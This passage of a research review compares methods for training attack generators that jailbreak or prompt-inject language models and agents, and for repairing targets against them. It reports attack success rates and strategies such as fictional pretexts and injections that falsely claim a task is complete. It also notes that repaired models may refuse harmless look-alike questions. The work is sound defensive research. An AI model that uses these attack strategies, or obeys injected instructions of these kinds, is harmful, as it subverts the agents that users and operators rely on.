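4. It resets the generator to its starting weights, clears its memory of recent attacks and returns to step 1 with the repaired target.
5. After five rounds, it trains a generator to imitate the attacks from all the rounds together.

The reward contains the factor exp(h/β), where h is the judge's estimate and β is 0.1. Suppose the starting model writes two attacks equally often, one about privacy with h = 0.95 and one about hate with h = 0.6. The ideal generator then writes the privacy attack 33 times as often as the hate attack. If a repair cuts the privacy attack's h to 0.05, the ideal generator switches to writing the hate attack 245 times as often as the privacy attack, without using any measure of distance between attacks.

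This works only if the repair covers roughly the right range of prompts. If the target learns to refuse only the exact wordings it was trained on, paraphrases still earn the reward, and the search keeps returning to the same failure. If the target learns to refuse too much, the search may miss faults in the original model because the repaired copy no longer shows them.

Without the repairs, the GFlowNet's published examples were all questions about how to find someone's home or location, which the judge classified as privacy violations. With repairs, the examples covered six of the judge's 11 hazard categories. At least one of the six is doubtful, because the example for dangerous specialised advice is an ordinary question about treating tetanus that got an ordinary medical answer. Measured variety rose from round to round and levelled off after five rounds.

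For the smallest target, training took 22 hours 34 minutes, and the repairs added 1 hour 18 minutes, or 5.8 per cent. Repairing a much larger target would take longer.

### Which attacks still get through

To compare repairs, Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 attacks from each generator and fine-tuned the original targets to refuse them. They then attacked each repaired model with every generator's prompts. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over the four targets. REINFORCE, the novelty bonus and the GFlowNet without repairs are the earlier training methods.

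| Attacks used for repair | REINFORCE attacks | Novelty-bonus attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| REINFORCE | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| Novelty bonus | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Every repair blocked nearly all attacks from its own generator, so developers would learn little by testing a repaired model only with the generator that supplied its training data. Testing it with attacks from other generators is more informative. A model repaired with REINFORCE's near-identical prompts still failed on more than half of the prompts from Active Attacks, but a model repaired with Active Attacks prompts never failed on more than half of REINFORCE's. The repair sets were all the same size, so the number of attacks can't explain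 the difference.

The paper's best-known figures come from one target, Qwen2.5 1.5B. After repair with GFlowNet attacks, that model failed on 31.28 per cent of the prompts from Active Attacks. After repair with Active Attacks, it failed on 0.07 per cent of the GFlowNet's prompts. Yun and colleagues divide one by the other and report a gain of more than 400 times, but 0.07 per cent is less than one failure per 1,024 prompts, so the ratio means little. The 31.28 per cent also had a standard deviation of 25.5 points over three runs. The four-model averages of 28.1 and 0.2 per cent are better evidence, and they also favour Active Attacks.

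The attacks found on Qwen2.5 1.5B also helped repair nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. After training on these attacks, the nine models resisted between 97 and 99 per cent of the test attacks. When trained on GFlowNet attacks instead, eight of them resisted 56 to 91 per cent. The ninth, Llama 3.1 8B, did equally well with either set.

The experiment has two important limits. The attacks were at most 20 tokens long and mostly plain questions, so they added variety in topic but hardly any in ways of disguising a request. The test for side effects was six general benchmarks, on which scores barely changed. These benchmarks don't measure whether the repaired model refuses harmless questions that resemble attacks, which is a real risk because the repair set can include questions about tetanus.

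### Training the attacker and the target together

Other systems repair the target much more often. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed AdvGRPO at Microsoft and describe it in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. It trains the generator for ten steps, then the target for ten, and keeps alternating for up to 500 steps. It trains both with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same task and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

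The target model, Qwen2.5 7B, improved a great deal but unevenly after training with the stronger of two generators. The table shows attack success against it before and after this training.

| Test set | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 93% |
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 75% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 75% |
| DAN, jailbreaks collected from public use | 39.3% | 24.0% | 39% |

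Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the target did poorly on DAN because the generator had shown it so few kinds of attack. In a separate test against a fixed target, the generator nearly always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for less predictable wording led it to mention documentaries, screenplays and training courses too, but it still used a fictional or professional pretext, and its success rate fell from 84 to 73 per cent. A second method, which adjusted the training updates to keep the wording from becoming predictable, left both success and variety about the same.

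Their explanation for DAN is plausible but untested, because they never trained the target against a more varied generator. AdvGame, a rival system with a different training method, reduced attack success on DAN to 10.3 per cent.

### Diversity fell while success rose

Tava tried to reproduce the loss of diversity with different models and defined in advance what would count as a loss. The generator was Qwen2.5 14B and the target was Phi-4-mini. In each round, the generator trained twice and the target once. For each training update, the generator wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, such as a request for help with a crime, and earned a reward only for successful attacks. The target then learned to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given.

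After every update, the generator also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours kept out of training. If d_b is the mean cosine distance between the attacks on behaviour b, then

Attack Diversity Retention = Σ d_b(trained) / Σ d_b(untrained), summed over the behaviours.

A value of 1 means that the generator has kept all its original spread. The rule required the value and its whole 95 per cent interval to be below 0.75 while attacks remained effective. Success in this table is the share of behaviours for which the first attack worked on the unrepaired target.

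| Run | Retention, round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 | Round 12, similar lengths compared | Success, start to round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% to 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% to 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% to 77% |

All three runs first met the rule at round 12. In two of them, diversity initially rose, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, so an experiment that ended after one round could have shown the opposite result.

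Tava stopped at round 12 partly to save money, and made the decision after seeing that all three runs had just fallen below the limit. The published intervals don't account for this decision, so they are probably too narrow. Tava also used only a small development set of 26 behaviours, and not the two larger test sets, which have 380 behaviours in total. These problems make the 0.75 limit hard to rely on. The drop in variety is more convincing, since at least 22 of the 25 behaviours that could be compared had less varied attacks at the end than at the start.

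Part of the fall occurred because the attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and the embeddings of longer attacks tend to be closer together. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention was about 0.7 instead of 0.62.

The strategies also changed. An automatic labeller found hypothetical or fictional framing in none of the untrained generators' 20 successes, but in 63 per cent of successes at the end of training. One run finished with 79 per cent of its successes using that framing. Another finished with its successes divided fairly evenly among four strategies but lost just as much embedding distance, so the retention score is a poor guide to how many strategies are left.

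### Why one search spread out and the other narrowed

Both systems repaired the target as they went, but Active Attacks found new categories while Tava's generators converged, most likely because Tava's repairs were weaker. In Tava's runs, the share of attacks that worked on the target as repaired so far rose from about 4 per cent to 40 per cent. Old attacks kept earning rewards, so training did not push the generator away from them. Each round, the target trained on at most 64 successful attacks, although the generator was producing around 1,200 per round by the end. Active Attacks trained its target for 200 steps on all the attacks saved so far.

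Resetting the generator probably matters too. A generator that has learned one approach will find variations on it more easily than something new, and only Active Attacks returned the generator to its starting weights. None of the published comparisons resets the generator without repairing the target, so the effects of the reset and the repair can't be separated.

Tava's generator was also trained to maximise success, whereas a GFlowNet is trained to sample attacks in proportion to their reward. But when Yun and colleagues added their repairs to REINFORCE and to the novelty bonus, both methods produced attacks that got past more defences. Repairs can therefore help without a GFlowNet, though this comparison measured the attacks' success rather than their variety.

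Some of the contrast comes from what each study measured. Tava gave the generator its harmful goal, so only wording and strategy could vary. Yun and colleagues let the generator choose its topic and counted hazard categories. Three of their six example attacks on Qwen2.5 1.5B open with the same phrase, and the same set of attacks could score well on topics and badly on retention. Their final generator also imitated attacks from every round, while Tava measured the generator at each point in training. A generator that replaces one strategy with another looks narrow at any one point, although its history contains both.

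Tava's experiment has no comparison run with a fixed target, so it can't show whether training the two models together caused the narrowing or slowed it. *Chasing Moving Targets* made that comparison, and its generator used a wider range of tactics against a learning target than against a fixed one. A learning target may therefore slow the narrowing without preventing it.

Developers can also draw on outside sources to vary the attacks. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes an attacker and a defender that train in turns. Before this training begins, GPT-4o extracts ideas from a large collection of research papers on jailbreaks, so the attacker does not have to discover every strategy itself.

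### More successful attacks, weaker repair

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a better attacker leads to a better repair. It studied indirect prompt injection against agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and banking software. The attacker hides an instruction in what the agent reads, and the agent should ignore it and finish the user's task.

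They trained two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and *PISmith* (2026), on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. Both train by GRPO and have some protection against repetition. PISmith adds a bonus for unpredictable wording, and RL-Hammer's designers tried rewards for differences in wording and in embeddings. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 per cent of the training tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33.39 per cent. PISmith collected 7,132 successful attacks, and RL-Hammer 4,282.

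The researchers then repaired copies of Qwen3-4B with each collection, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. They tested the repaired agents on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack not used in the training. One was a fixed set of injections that imitate chat formatting. The other two were search programs that rewrite an injection up to about 250 times per task. Worst-case attack success, the highest of the three rates, was 47.5 per cent after repair with attacks from PISmith, the more successful attacker, and 27.5 per cent after repair with RL-Hammer's.

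He and colleagues also repaired the models by imitation, training them to act as they would have without the injection, and repeated the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, PISmith's attacks gave the weaker repair with both training methods. The worst case was 27.5 per cent compared with 25.0 for reinforcement learning, and 20.0 per cent compared with 15.0 for imitation. The exception was imitation on Qwen3-4B, where PISmith's attacks gave the better repair, with a worst case of 12.5 per cent compared with 15.0.

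With 40 tasks, each success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so three of the four differences amount to only one or two tasks. The first difference, 19 tasks against 11, is large, but if the tasks were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in ten. The researchers also picked tasks on which the unrepaired Qwen3-4B was known to fail, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks. The results are good evidence that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee a better repair, but weak evidence that it usually leads to a worse one.

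### A dictionary of attack strategies

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith was applying the same few strategies to more and more tasks. To check, they needed to compare strategies without being misled by differences in wording or details such as account numbers. They adapted a method from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to break jailbreak prompts down into recurring strategies and learned a dictionary of them. They also cite that work for the finding that resistance to unseen attacks depends on the variety of the training attacks as well as their number.

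The dictionary for prompt injections is built in four steps:

1. A small language model reads each successful injection and explains, without mentioning the particular task, how it diverts the agent. One injection can produce several explanations.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector x.
3. The program learns up to 32 vectors, the columns of a table D, that can be combined to reproduce the explanations.
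4. A language model names and describes each column, and the program merges any that are nearly the same.

To reproduce an explanation, the program looks for the weights γ that minimise

½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ · Σ |γₖ|.

The first term measures how badly the combination fits, and the second penalizes using many entries at once. One entry in the finished dictionary describes injections that falsely state that the user's task is already complete. Another describes injections that present the new instruction as an item on the agent's own task list.

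The Explainability Score measures how much of a new attack the dictionary covers. The program finds the five entries with the largest weights and gives them to a language model, which lists the parts of the attack and marks those the entries explain. Essential parts count double. The resulting grade, from 1 to 5, is rescaled by the program to a score from 0 (unexplained) to 1 (fully explained).

Suppose an attack has three essential parts, each with a weight of 2, and one minor part with a weight of 1. If the entries explain everything except the minor part, they cover 6/7 of the weight, or 86 per cent, which earns a grade of 4 and a score of 0.75. If they miss one essential part, they cover 71 per cent, which earns a 2. The grader then subtracts a point for the missing essential part, which lowers the grade to 1 and the score to 0. An attack with one new essential part therefore gets the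 same score as a completely new one.

The researchers built dictionaries from the attacks that each generator had found so far, and scored how well the dictionaries explained the unseen chat-formatting injections. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first 50 of 250 training steps. This fits the idea that the extra successful attacks repeated earlier strategies. The drop also shows that the score can fall even when no strategy has been lost from the collection, because frequent strategies can crowd a rare one out of a dictionary with 32 places.

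### Rewarding successes that the dictionary cannot explain

PIPETTE's own generator receives an extra reward of

success × (1 − Explainability Score),

where success is 1 or 0. A familiar attack that works earns almost nothing extra, and a new one that works earns up to 1. A failed attack earns nothing, so the generator can't profit from strange text that has no effect on the agent.

Every 25 training steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary, keeping the old explanations and adding those from new attacks with a score below 0.5. If the dictionary never changed, the generator could find one strategy missing from it and repeat that strategy for the rest of training. If the program built the dictionary from only recent attacks, the generator could return to older strategies no longer in it. Between rebuilds, the generator can still receive the full extra reward many times for the same new strategy.

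The generator succeeded on 70.5 per cent of the training tasks with Qwen3-4B and 41.1 per cent with Llama, more than either rival. Its dictionaries also explained the unseen injections better, with scores of about 0.60 and 0.77. The next table compares the repairs, and each cell gives the worst-case attack success followed by the share of ordinary tasks the repaired agent completed with no attack present. Before repair, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9 per cent of the ordinary tasks and Llama 40.2 per cent.

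| Model and repair method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5%, 54.6% | 47.5%, 60.8% | 20.0%, 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0%, 49.5% | 12.5%, 53.6% | 2.5%, 58.8% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0%, 29.9% | 27.5%, 25.8% | 10.0%, 35.1% |
| Llama, imitation | 15.0%, 15.5% | 20.0%, 16.5% | 5.0%, 29.9% |

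Attacks succeeded least often against agents repaired with PIPETTE's attacks in all four settings. In three of the four, these agents also completed more ordinary tasks than agents repaired with either rival method's attacks, so they did not become safer simply by doing less.

The full system adds a new repair method. It trains the agent to check what it reads for hidden instructions and to check that each planned action serves the user's request. It also rewards tokens that are more likely when the agent is told to ignore the injection than when it is told to obey it. Against the stronger search program, attack success fell from 70 to 5 per cent on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 30 per cent for SecOPD, an earlier defence. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 92.5 to 10 per cent. Both models completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. The effect of varied attacks can't be separated from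 that of the repair method in these results, because both changed together.

### Variety or another difference between the datasets

Besides having the extra reward, PIPETTE's generator trained on more tasks than the other generators. It drew 12 tasks per step and the others drew four, which over 250 steps came to 3,000 tasks and 1,000 tasks respectively. On Llama, its successful attacks covered about 230 different tasks, compared with 153 for PISmith and 141 for RL-Hammer. A wider range of tasks could improve a repair even if the strategies were the same.

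The comparison with PISmith on Qwen3-4B is cleaner. PIPETTE's collection contained 8,299 attacks covering about 395 tasks, and PISmith's contained 7,132 covering about 385. After reinforcement learning, the model repaired with PIPETTE's attacks failed on eight of the 40 test tasks, and the model repaired with PISmith's failed on 19. After imitation, the failures were one and five. Neither the number of attacks nor the range of tasks can easily explain these differences.

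Other explanations remain. Before the main training, PIPETTE's generator was given preliminary training on some simple attacks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that also supplied the 40 test tasks. He and colleagues excluded those attacks from the tests, but the preliminary training may still have given the generator an advantage. They also did not train the same generator without the extra reward, which would have been the most direct check. They acknowledge that nobody has compared the grader used for the Explainability Score with human judgement, and that low coverage of strategies may not be the only cause of the weaker repairs.

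Active Attacks avoids some of these problems because every repair set had 1,024 attacks. But its generators searched for attacks on targets that had already been partly repaired, so the attacks may have been harder to block as well as more varied. An attacker's strength can matter separately from the variety of its attacks. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter generator with a 14-billion-parameter one, attack success on WildJailbreak after repair fell from 31.7 to 21.2 per cent, and they did not report that the larger generator was more varied.

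Together, the experiments make it likely that variety improves repair, and they show fairly clearly that more successful attacks of the same kind are a poor substitute for variety. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from variety. A direct test would draw two repair sets from one collection, with the same tasks, the same number of attacks and similar success rates, but few strategies in one set and many in the other. PIPETTE's dictionary could supply the strategy labels, although people would first need to check them.
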